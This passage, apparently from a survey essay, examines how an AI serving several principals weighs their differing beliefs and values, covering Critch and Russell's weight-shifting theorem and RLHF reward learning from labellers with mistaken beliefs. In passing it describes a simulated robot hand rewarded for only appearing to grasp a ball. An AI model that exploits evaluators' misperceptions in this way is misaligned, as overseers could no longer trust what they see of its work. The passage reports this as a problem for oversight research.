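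The same rule does much less harm when people are unsure of their values instead. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study people who accept the same probabilities but each have a set of utility functions. Here the mirror rule requires only that, for every way of picking one utility function from each person, the group's set includes some weighted sum of them, so the group doesn't have to follow one person. If Ben abstains on a patch, then, the AI can't tell how to respect his abstention until it knows whether he is unsure how likely a fault is or how much it would matter.

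When beliefs are imprecise, weaker unanimity rules make it possible again to take everyone into account. Danan and colleagues applied the Pareto principle only to options whose outcomes everyone ranks the same way. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and every probability in the group's range must be an average of probabilities that its members find plausible. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) also derive a set of group probabilities that contains only such averages.

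This rule still allows the group to discard inconvenient opinions. Suppose a reform would bring two people 30 each in one state and −70 each in another, so it is at least as good as the status quo only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. One person's range for that probability is 0.6 to 0.8 and the other's is 0.2 to 0.3. Neither is prepared to call the reform at least as good as the status quo, but a group that kept only the figure 0.8 would prefer it. Kurata and Nakamura prevent this by restricting their mirror rule in the same way. For every choice of one probability from each person's range, the group must then keep some average of them. For 0.6 and 0.3, for example, it must keep a probability between the two, which is too low to make the reform worth having.

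Under another rule, from Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu, the group has to respect an agreement only if each person would still agree using each of the others' probabilities. The agreement to duel doesn't meet this condition, because each man would give himself only a 15 percent chance of winning using the other's probabilities. The agreement on the patch in the opening example doesn't either, because Ann would reject the patch at Ben's 0.5. Kurata and Nakamura extend this rule to ranges of probabilities and show that it permits exactly the same ways of combining people as the Pareto principle restricted to shared tastes.

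Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too strict for people who hold ranges of probabilities. A practical difficulty with a rule based on shared tastes is that the AI must first establish that Ann and Ben rank the outcomes alike. To use the rule based on swapping beliefs, the AI must know what each of them believes and wants.

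## An AI that acts over time for people with different beliefs

The rules for combining Ann's and Ben's views apply to one decision at a time. An AI that works for them for months will also see how their predictions turn out, and Ann and Ben can plan for this when they set it up. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers agreements that can't be made better for one person without making the other worse off, when each judges by their own beliefs. It proves that under any such agreement, the AI must shift weight towards the wishes of whoever predicts better.

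### A bet on the colour of a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to each, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change their mind.

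The robot could split the cake, which is worth 20 to each. Or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

and so does Bob, so both prefer this plan. In effect, they have bet their halves on the colour.

A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights cannot carry out the plan. With equal weights, it always splits the cake, because splitting gives a total of 40 and giving it all to one person gives 30. If Alice has more than two thirds of the weight, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if she has less than one third, Bob does. If she has exactly one third or two thirds, splitting the cake scores the same as giving it all to the person with more weight. The robot could then let the colour decide, but the other person would still never get more than half.

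The robot can carry out this plan by multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has seen. If Alice's and Bob's weights start at 1 to 1 and the cake is red, they become 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3, so Alice gets it. If the cake is green, the weights become 1 to 9 and Bob gets it. Any starting ratio between 2 to 9 and 9 to 2 leads to the same plan.

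If Alice were only 60 percent sure of red and Bob only 60 percent sure of green, the robot would split the cake whatever its color. A red cake would move the weights to just 3 to 2 in Alice's favor, which is not enough to give her all of it. Both would prefer the split to the bet, which would be worth only 18 to each.

### Why the weights follow the predictions

The theorem covers any number of steps. Each principal has a model of the world, which gives the probabilities of how an action will change the world and what the robot will observe. Each also has a utility function over everything that might happen. The two models must share the same actions, possible observations and number of steps, but can otherwise differ completely. The robot remembers all it has seen and done.

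Critch and Russell assume that when the principals build the robot, they have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and of the robot's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action after every possible history. These beliefs are the principals' priors relative to what the robot is about to observe. Under the conditions of Aumann's theorem, people with a common prior could not disagree while having common knowledge of each other's beliefs, so this setting is for people with different priors.

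To prove the theorem, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs, and Bob's, by his. The robot can choose randomly between two policies at the start, with any odds, so every point on the line between two available points is also available. This makes the set of points convex. It follows that if no available point is better for one person without being worse for the other, the current point maximizes some weighted sum of the two coordinates.

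Critch and Russell then treat the two weights as probabilities in an imaginary lottery. The robot has a probability equal to Alice's weight of being in the world she describes, where it has to serve her utility function. Otherwise it is in the world Bob describes and has to serve his. The robot can judge which world it is in only from what it observes. Its expected utility in this lottery equals the weighted sum, so Alice and Bob cannot jointly improve on a policy that is best for the lottery.

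An agent that does not know which of two worlds it is in should update by Bayes' rule. Each observation multiplies the odds of being in Alice's world by the probability she gave to it, divided by the probability Bob gave to it. At every step, the robot therefore chooses the action that maximizes

*a* × *P*(Alice) × Alice's expected utility + *b* × *P*(Bob) × Bob's expected utility

Here *a* and *b* are the starting weights, and *P*(Alice) and *P*(Bob) are the probabilities, under each person's model, of everything the robot has observed so far, given its actions. Each expected utility uses that person's own beliefs, updated on the same observations. When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, *P*(Alice) equals *P*(Bob), so the ratio of the weights never changes and the formula reduces to the weighted sum in Harsanyi's aggregation theorem.

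The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that serving one person and ignoring the other also leaves no room for a joint improvement, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. Critch also discusses taking the lottery literally, as if the robot were learning whose utility function is correct. That reading confuses facts with values. If the cake turns out to be red, Alice predicted the colour better, but this is no evidence that she deserves cake more than Bob.

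### Whether the robot should settle the bet

| The robot's plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total they actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Give it all to whoever was right | 27 | 27 | 30 |

Alice and Bob expect a total of 54 from the bet, but they can only get 30. If they shared any one probability of red, they would value the bet at 30 in total and the split at 40. Alice would prefer the bet only if that probability were above two thirds, and Bob only if it were below one third. No shared belief could make both prefer the bet, so it fails the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues.

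The bet is wasteful even if Alice is right. With a 0.9 chance of red, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and split it otherwise. That is also worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27 to her, but 6 to Bob. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) proved a similar result for a standard model of trade. If two people have different beliefs and both end up with something to consume, an allocation that is optimal by their own beliefs is not optimal under the true probabilities, whatever those are. Blume and colleagues add that people with wrong beliefs would regret their decisions if they knew the truth.

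This does not settle what the robot should do instead. Splitting the cake makes both people better off only if the chance of red is between one third and two thirds. If Alice's 0.9 is correct, a split leaves her worse off by 7 in expectation. Blume and colleagues concede that market designers know the true probabilities no better than traders do, and say they see no fully convincing way to judge welfare when beliefs differ.

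The case for allowing the bet is that Alice and Bob know exactly what they disagree about, both want to bet, and nobody else is affected. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) asks whether society should ever stop two such people. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* shows that a regulator who forbids such bets must reject at least one of three conditions. The conditions are that the regulator allows trades between people with identical beliefs, allows several unrelated trades of this kind together if it allows them separately, and allows either of two unrelated trades alone if it allows both together.

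Critch and Russell have a more practical reason to care about what people want in advance. People may otherwise refuse to share an AI. If Alice and Bob could each get 25 by buying separate robots, they would share one if it got them 27 each, but not if it got them 20. Two nations that cannot agree on a joint AI might race to build their own and neglect safety. Losing a quarter of the cake's total value may be a small loss compared with such a race.

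Even so, Critch does not recommend the formula. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Critch said the theorem describes what follows if people adopt every available joint improvement, and added, "I don't think that's how you should do things". Cooperation and fairness conflict here because the terms that attract people with false beliefs will also hurt them. Critch's main fear about the work was that somebody would simply run the formula, and that people would sign up to an arrangement that looked excellent to all of them but turned out terribly for some.

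Even a robot that knows everything Alice and Bob believe and want needs a rule for choosing between the split and the bet. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) makes this point about language models that recommend one option to two users. When plausible rules lead to different options, whoever picks the rule settles the conflict, however well the model understands the users. Alice and Bob should therefore decide explicitly whether they want their robot to settle bets, knowing that the bets may involve much more than cake.

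### How a poor forecaster loses a say over values

Suppose Ann is certain that 10 percent of the coding agent's patches are faulty, and Ben is certain that 50 percent are. In fact, 20 percent are. Ann and Ben have an AI that follows the formula and starts by weighting them equally. After 20 patches, four of them faulty, Ann's weight is about 19 times Ben's:

(0.1⁴ × 0.9¹⁶) ÷ 0.5²⁰ ≈ 19

After 100 patches with 20 faults, Ann's weight is about 2.8 million times Ben's. By then, the AI practically ignores Ben whenever he and Ann want different things. It does this even when deciding whether it may wake him at night, though he has made no false predictions about that.

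Ann was also wrong, but less wrong. Economists have found the same pattern in markets. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) studies people who follow the Kelly rule, betting a larger share of their wealth the further their probability is from the market's. After each bet, a person's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the market's probability. Suppose Alice and Bob each bring 100 dollars to a bet on the cake, and the market's probability of red is 0.5. If the cake is red, Alice, who gave red a probability of 0.9, ends up with 180 dollars, and Bob, who gave it 0.1, ends up with 20, which is again a ratio of 9 to 1. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) show that among equally patient traders with fixed beliefs, a trader whose beliefs are closer to the truth than everyone else's eventually holds almost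 all the wealth, even if those beliefs are false.

The formula penalises people much less when they are willing to learn. When Ann and Ben used the scanner to judge whether the coding agent was careless, she started at 0.1 and he at 0.5, but 14 flags in 20 patches made both nearly certain that it was. Under the formula, Ben's weight would then be about five times Ann's, because he initially gave the truth five times the probability that she did. The ratio would hardly change after that, since they would now make almost the same predictions. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, likewise found that markets favour people who learn by Bayes' rule and have not ruled out the truth, other things being equal.

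A factor of five is still a heavy penalty for one mistaken starting opinion. Ann and Ben could avoid it by giving the AI separate weights for beliefs and values. The AI would take a weighted average of their probabilities and update it by Bayes' rule, which shifts the weights on beliefs towards the better predictor. The weights on their utilities would stay fixed. If Alice and Bob's robot were built this way, with equal weights on utilities, it would split the cake whatever its colour. They would give up a bet that both wanted, but neither person's values would count for less because of a bad forecast.

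### Keeping the agreement after the bet

When the red cake appears, Bob knows that he will get nothing. He agreed to this, but now he has a reason to back out. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the principals still uphold them after the bets are settled.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell tested when a losing principal would notice that it was losing. They call their approach "negotiable reinforcement learning", though the agent in the experiment receives both principals' beliefs and utilities in advance rather than having to learn them. The agent moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice makes one move in five fail.

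In one run, moves really did always succeed. The agent set off towards goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so after eight successes that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. Desai and colleagues estimated the reward the second principal would expect at each point by running 100 simulations in the world that principal believed in. The expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. A principal in this position could keep to the agreement for a long time and be tempted to leave only when the agent visibly changed course.

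In the other run, moves could fail, and the first one did. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so their weight dropped to zero and could never recover. If an overseer tells such an AI that something is impossible and it then happens, the overseer loses all future influence over the AI.

One remedy would be to guarantee each principal a minimum weight. This would resemble the limits on borrowing and trading that Blume and colleagues examine, some of which improve on unrestricted markets under a wide range of possible true probabilities. The principals would have to give up some bets that both wanted, but whoever lost the remaining bets would have more reason to stay in the agreement. People may also prefer this arrangement. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the experiment, doubted that people would insist on an agreement with no room for joint improvement,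 since they often prefer a fairer one.

### What the principals tell the AI

Another of the NeurIPS reviewers thought that the formula removed the temptation to cheat, because people gain influence by supplying a model that predicts well. The cake shows that this is wrong. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice, who is still 90 percent sure of red, says that she is only 50 percent sure. If the cake is red, the weights become 5 to 1 and she gets all of it. If it is green, they become 5 to 9, which leaves her just over a third of the weight, enough to make the robot split the cake. She now expects

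0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29

instead of 27. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than he would get from a simple split.

Alice can gain by lying because influence matters only when it changes what the robot does. If the cake is red, she needs twice Bob's weight to get all of it, and an honest report would give her nine times his. By understating her confidence, she gives up some of that surplus in exchange for more weight if the cake is green. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes a system in which each participant does best by reporting honestly, even when their beliefs differ. Each language model reports probabilities and chooses how much to stake, and its winnings depend on how accurate its report was compared with the others'. But unlike Alice, whose report determines who gets the cake, the models have nothing to gain or lose from any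 decision based on their reports.

Principals can also gain influence by withholding information. Suppose Ben's 0.5 comes from a test result that Ann has not seen. If the AI treats that 0.5 as a prior and the patch proves faulty, the AI multiplies his weight relative to hers by five. Critch wants people to share information before they share control of an AI. In the solo paper, he suggested that Alice might accept a smaller weight in return for what Bob knows.

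The formula assumes that the principals have already finished learning from each other. Critch told Filan that this is rarely true of people. Two people may argue about whether a loss of privacy will cause distress without noticing that they mean different things by "distress". In Critch's experience, talking for longer always uncovers some such misunderstanding or a difference in information. Critch also considers a common prior extremely unrealistic, so some disagreement may well remain however long people talk. But if Ann and Ben stop talking too early, an AI that follows the formula will penalize one of them for a misunderstanding that more conversation might have cleared up.

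## Learning values from people whose beliefs differ or are wrong

Critch and Russell's robot is given Alice's and Bob's beliefs and utilities, but the developers of a language model have to infer what people want, mostly from comparisons between outputs. Choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values, so the developers also need an assumption about what the labellers believe, and the usual method relies on a strong one that is left unstated.

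### How comparisons become a reward

The reward model in RLHF predicts which of two outputs a labeller will prefer from the difference between the rewards it gives them:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two outputs have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to choose either. A one-point lead raises the chance of choosing the higher-reward output to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model is the binary logit, a standard economic model of choice.

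Suppose 88 percent of labellers would rather reject a certain kind of patch than install it. The reward model then scores rejection two points higher than installation. The formula doesn't represent how likely the labellers think a fault is, so the gap may reflect pessimism about the patch or a dread of outages. Either way, the AI treats the gap as a fact about what people want. If the reward model isn't given test results, the AI will keep rejecting such patches even after tests show they are sound.

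### A labeller who thinks the edges wrap around

Labellers also compare short clips of an AI's behaviour. A clip usually ends before the task does, so a sensible labeller considers what will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three ways of scoring such clips, using a robot that looks for treasure on a grid.

For example, a robot starts in cell 2 of a row of seven cells with a wall at each end. Reaching the treasure in cell 7 earns 10 points, and each step loses 1 point. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to cell 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right, to cell 4. One labeller wrongly thinks that the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left would reappear in cell 7. This labeller prefers clip A, while a labeller who knows about the walls prefers clip B.

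In the formulas below, *r* is the reward for a step, *V* is the total reward a person expects from a position onwards, and *Q* is the total they expect after a particular move from it. The sums run over the steps in the clip.

| Score | Formula | Labeller who believes in wrapping | Labeller who knows about the walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ *r* | A: −1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ (*Q* − *V*) | A: 0, B: −3 | A: −2, B: 0 |
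| Bootstrapped return | Σ *r* + *V*(final position) | A: 8, B: 5 | A: 3, B: 5 |

The partial return counts only what happens in the clip. It favours A for both labellers because A is shorter, so it cannot explain why anyone would choose B. An AI that assumed labellers choose by this score would have to explain the choice of B by a reward for being in the middle of the row, mistaking a correct expectation for a goal.

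The cumulative advantage adds up how far each move falls short of the best one available. It predicts both labellers' choices, but an AI can still draw the wrong conclusion from those choices. Suppose the AI knows about the walls and assumes the labeller does too. From the mistaken labeller's choices, it learns that moving left is the best move from cell 1. In the real row, that move leaves the robot pressed against a wall, so the AI can explain the choice only by supposing that the labeller places a large reward on pushing left. A robot trained on that reward will push against the wall indefinitely.

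The bootstrapped return adds the value of the final position to the rewards in the clip. The AI estimates *r* and *V* together from the choices and does not assume that *V* is accurate. *V* then includes the labeller's mistakenly high estimate of cell 1, while *r* includes the step cost and the treasure. The AI can then ignore *V*, plan with *r* and its own knowledge of the walls, and go right.

The data can separate the two because *V* cancels out when both clips end in the same place. If one clip goes straight to cell 4 and another gets there after a detour, both labellers prefer the direct one, whatever they think about the edges. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, Marklund and Van Roy gave two artificial labellers the same goal, but only one believed that the edges wrapped around. The method recovered nearly the same reward function from each labeller's choices, with a typical error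 of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. It learned faster when every clip ended in the same cell.

Their alignment theorem gives general conditions for this to work. Some reward function must express the labeller's preferences over complete futures and over gambles between them. The labeller must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. They must imagine these futures using one fixed picture of how the AI will act and how the world will respond, and in that picture the effects of where a clip ends must fade in the long run. Then some pair of *r* and *V* accounts for all the labeller's choices between clips, and the *r* in any such pair also expresses their preferences over complete futures.

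The labeller's beliefs can be entirely wrong. But the requirement that effects fade excludes labellers who think the AI could do permanent damage, such as by deleting the only copy of a database, and overseers worry most about mistakes of that kind.

The method also depends on how people choose. It still works if they consider only what happens in the clip, since *V* is then zero everywhere. All three methods fail if people choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. Such a labeller would give full marks to a clip in which the robot pushes left from cell 1 and hits the wall, because they judge the move by where they expected it to lead. A real person would probably notice the wall and drop the belief. Marklund and Van Roy leave labellers who learn from the clips to later work.

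### When the labeller misreads what the AI did

The labeller on the grid sees everything that happens and is wrong only about what comes next, but people can also be wrong about what has already happened. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the ball.

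Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting such feedback to what the evaluator believed the AI had done. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features and add up how much they like each one:

feedback = sum over features of (believed strength × value)

true worth = sum over features of (actual strength × value)

If the AI knows which features the person believes are present, each rating gives it an equation for the values. In one of their examples, a child rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons:

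| Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The only values that fit all four ratings are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. An AI could use them to write a story this child would enjoy.

Some ambiguity remains if the values could change without affecting any rating. Suppose an engineer rates several pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The believed strength of "vulnerability" is then zero in every equation, so the ratings don't depend on the value the engineer places on it. A reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as one that penalizes them.

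One more piece of code can solve this. Suppose the engineer gives 5 to the code with the missed vulnerability, believing it to be merely valid, and −15 to another valid piece in which they do notice a vulnerability. The difference puts the value of a vulnerability at −20, so the AI can work out that the first piece also deserved −15, even if the engineer never discovers the mistake. In general, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the feature combinations people believe they have seen can be added and subtracted to produce every combination that can really occur. Knowledge about values can also make up for a missing example. If children who like scary stories were known to dislike moral lessons to exactly the same degree, the AI would not need the scary story.

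This avoids the identification problem by supplying the beliefs from outside. The AI has to know that the engineer missed the vulnerability and have a list of every feature the engineer cares about. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a substitute model, as long as it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true one could. They suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they do not test the idea. A richer substitute is more likely to include the right features, but it may leave more ambiguity, so people would have to rate more examples.

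### Labels that depend on how able the AI seems

A labeller who sees a clip perfectly and understands the world can still misjudge the AI. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues model a labeller who scores each move by how well the labeller expects this particular AI to perform afterwards.

They measure a labeller's error against an ideal belief, the one whose labels would produce the best AI that training on those comparisons could achieve. If the AI will always be somewhat clumsy, the ideal labeller takes that into account. Suppose the labeller misjudges the value of one move in one situation by *δ*. Then

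lost return ≤ *δ* ÷ (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. A wrong label can make the AI choose a move that is worse by at most *δ*. In the worst case the AI keeps returning to that situation and loses *δ* + *γδ* + *γ*²*δ* and so on, which adds up to the bound. An error of 2 costs at most 20 when *γ* is 0.9, and at most 200 when it is 0.99.

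The proof assumes clips of a single step, labellers who make no accidental errors, and an AI that learns each situation separately and follows every label. Real AI models generalize, so one bad label can affect their behaviour in other situations. The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because an error about a situation the AI rarely meets does little harm.

Dandekar and colleagues then simulated an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent made a random move some fraction of the time, and a simulated labeller assumed a fraction that could be right or wrong. The table gives the average return after training:

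| Labeller assumes | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The agent that moved at random 10 percent of the time did better when the labeller believed it was flawless. Larger errors in belief did not always do more harm. In this grid, underrating a flawless agent lowered the result by at least 4.4 points, while believing the most error-prone agent was flawless lowered it by only about 1.1.

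To find out whether real people's labels depend on such beliefs, the researchers recruited 259 people for a study of self-driving cars. One group first watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and left less room for error.

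After attention checks and random removals to balance the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen the safe car (*p* = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that across all pairs of one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the safe car. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either.

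This is decent evidence that a short video can change people's labels, but the effect is small and the analysis used only answers in which people reported extreme confidence. Why the labels changed is less certain. Seeing a crash may lower people's opinion of the car, but it may also remind them how bad crashes are, which would be a change in values. In comments written just after the videos, people who had seen the crash described the car's skills as less safe, which supports the first explanation. The study did not train a car on the labels, so it does not show how much worse a car trained on them would drive.

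Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers clips of how the current AI behaves before they label anything. The clips have to be representative, because a developer could get bolder labels by hiding the AI's failures.

### Same goals, different beliefs, one reward model

A reward model trained on several labellers' judgments can go wrong even if the labellers all want the same thing. Suppose Ann, Ben and a third engineer, Cara, review patches to which an AI can add any of three changes that speed up the software: caching results, running tasks in parallel and skipping a repeated check. They all value a working patch at 10 points plus 1 for each change, and a patch that breaks the software at 0. Ann thinks caching has a 90 percent chance of breaking the software, Ben thinks the same of running tasks in parallel, and Cara thinks the same of skipping the check. Each considers the other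 two changes safe.

The AI's developers ask three reviewers, Ann, Ben and Cara, to compare patches that differ by a single change. Ben and Cara prefer the version with caching, and Ann prefers the version without it. The other two changes also win by two votes to one. A reward model fitted to these votes gives each change ln 2, or about 0.69 points, so the AI learns to add all three. But each reviewer thinks a patch with all three changes has a 90% chance of failing. Its expected value to each of them is 0.1 × 13 = 1.3, compared with 10 for the plain patch. The AI has learned to value the changes whether or not the software works, which none of the reviewers does, and it chooses this patch even though all three prefer the plain one.

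Averaging their beliefs would have avoided this. Under the averaged beliefs, each change would have a 30 percent chance of breaking the software. Adding one to a plain patch would lower the patch's expected value from 10 to 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, so the AI would not add it.

What the AI learns also depends on which outputs labellers compare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if labellers compare all pairs of outputs equally often, and the reward model is free to give every output its own score, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Of the eight possible patches in the example, the plain one would then come first, with 12 wins out of 21, and the one with all three changes would come last, with 9. The AI would have learned the opposite lesson from the same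 people with the same opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference", and that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

Borda count ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the few low-income students.

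Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from two labellers by fitting each one's choices separately. A natural extension, which might fix the patch example, would fit one shared reward *r* to everybody and a separate belief term *V* to each person. The reviewers would also have to compare clips of what happens after installation, such as software crashing or running faster. They agree about those outcomes, so their comparisons would reveal their shared values, and Ann's fear of caching would go into her *V*. The AI could then test caching and act on the result.

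I think this would help, on two conditions. The first is that the data must record who made each comparison. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) notes that major public preference datasets either use a single annotator per example or merge several annotators' answers into one label.

The people must also share a reward. If Ben minds crashes more than the others, a model that fits one *r* to everybody may attribute the difference to his *V*. The AI would then treat his values as a forecast that evidence can correct. To check for this, the developers could fit a separate *r* to each person and compare how these rewards rank clips with the same ending, where expectations about the future cancel out. If the rankings differ, the people disagree about more than the future. But the check needs many comparisons from each person, and few people would make 15,000 even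 for a small grid.

An easier alternative is to stop forcing disagreements into one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues learn a range of possible scores for each output, which helps developers detect when a hidden factor is dividing the labellers. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains AI judges to predict what share of people would prefer each of two answers. Its labels came from an AI model playing randomly chosen personas, so the results may not carry over to people. Both methods keep a split of 60 to 40 visible, but neither shows whether it comes from beliefs or values.

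Li and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of labels, their best judge was trained on one label for each of 50,000 examples rather than ten labels for each of 5,000. This is an efficient way to learn to predict how labels split, but a dataset with one label per example contains no disagreements to examine.

### Why simplicity does not identify the mistakes

All these methods assume that people pursue their goals sensibly, given what they believe, but people also forget, procrastinate and miscalculate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which includes the person's biases and errors and turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

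Ben's votes, for example, fit a man who wants working software and reasons fairly well. They also fit a man who wants nothing and votes this way by reflex, one who values each of these votes for its own sake, and one who wants the software to fail but always picks the worst way to make that happen. All four explanations predict the same votes, so observing more votes cannot show which is correct.

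When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any program must contain enough information to reproduce Ben's behaviour. The reflex explanation contains almost nothing else, so it is about as short as possible. A reasonable account of Ben is longer because it also has to specify which of his votes were mistakes. The account in which he wants the opposite and plans perversely is hardly longer than the reasonable one, because it only reverses two signs. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the reflex explanation and fails to exclude the perverse one.

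The argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the reasonable account is a single symbol, but that design would already assume the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake. It cannot deduce these from behaviour. The two axioms about clips and the list of features an engineer cares about are both partly assumptions of this kind. An AI may still be able to learn values, because people often agree about which of their own and other people's actions are mistakes. It can learn those judgements, but it has to accept them without proof.

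### Which disagreements reflect a preference

Some labels may reflect no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale for about 20 percent of near-identical pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

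The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material by likely cause. They classed 57 percent as non-attitudes, answers from people who had no opinion to report, and 32 percent as preferences people formed on the spot. These figures cover only the inconsistent ratings, and the sorting relied on judgement.

Inconsistent annotators can also bias the aggregate results. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. But Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether this filtering would produce a better AI. The filtering would also give less say to people with more permissive views, some of whom may hold them sincerely.

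Most disagreement between different people is not due to carelessness, however. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30 percent of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely errors. They argue that developers should preserve this variation for its own sake because it reflects the plurality of human values. Their argument is persuasive when the labellers differ over values. But if Ann and Cara disagree about caching because one of them is wrong about how often it fails, preserving their disagreement doesn't serve either person's values.

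Some disagreements arise only because labellers must pick a single best answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants could accept as many of three answers as they liked. For 79 percent of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people who judged them. For example, someone asked when Malaysia became independent might accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when the larger federation formed. The 79 percent figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80 percent of prompts would have met the same standard. Still, the study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, and a forced choice would make some of them appear to disagree.

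Repeating a question can reveal that someone has no real opinion, but it cannot show that a stable answer expresses a value rather than a belief. Ann would reject caching every time she was asked, so a consistency check would count this as a genuine preference, even though one good test might change her mind. To detect that her answer depends on a prediction, the labelling form would have to include a question about what she expects to happen as well as one about which patch she prefers.

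## AI mediation between overseers who disagree

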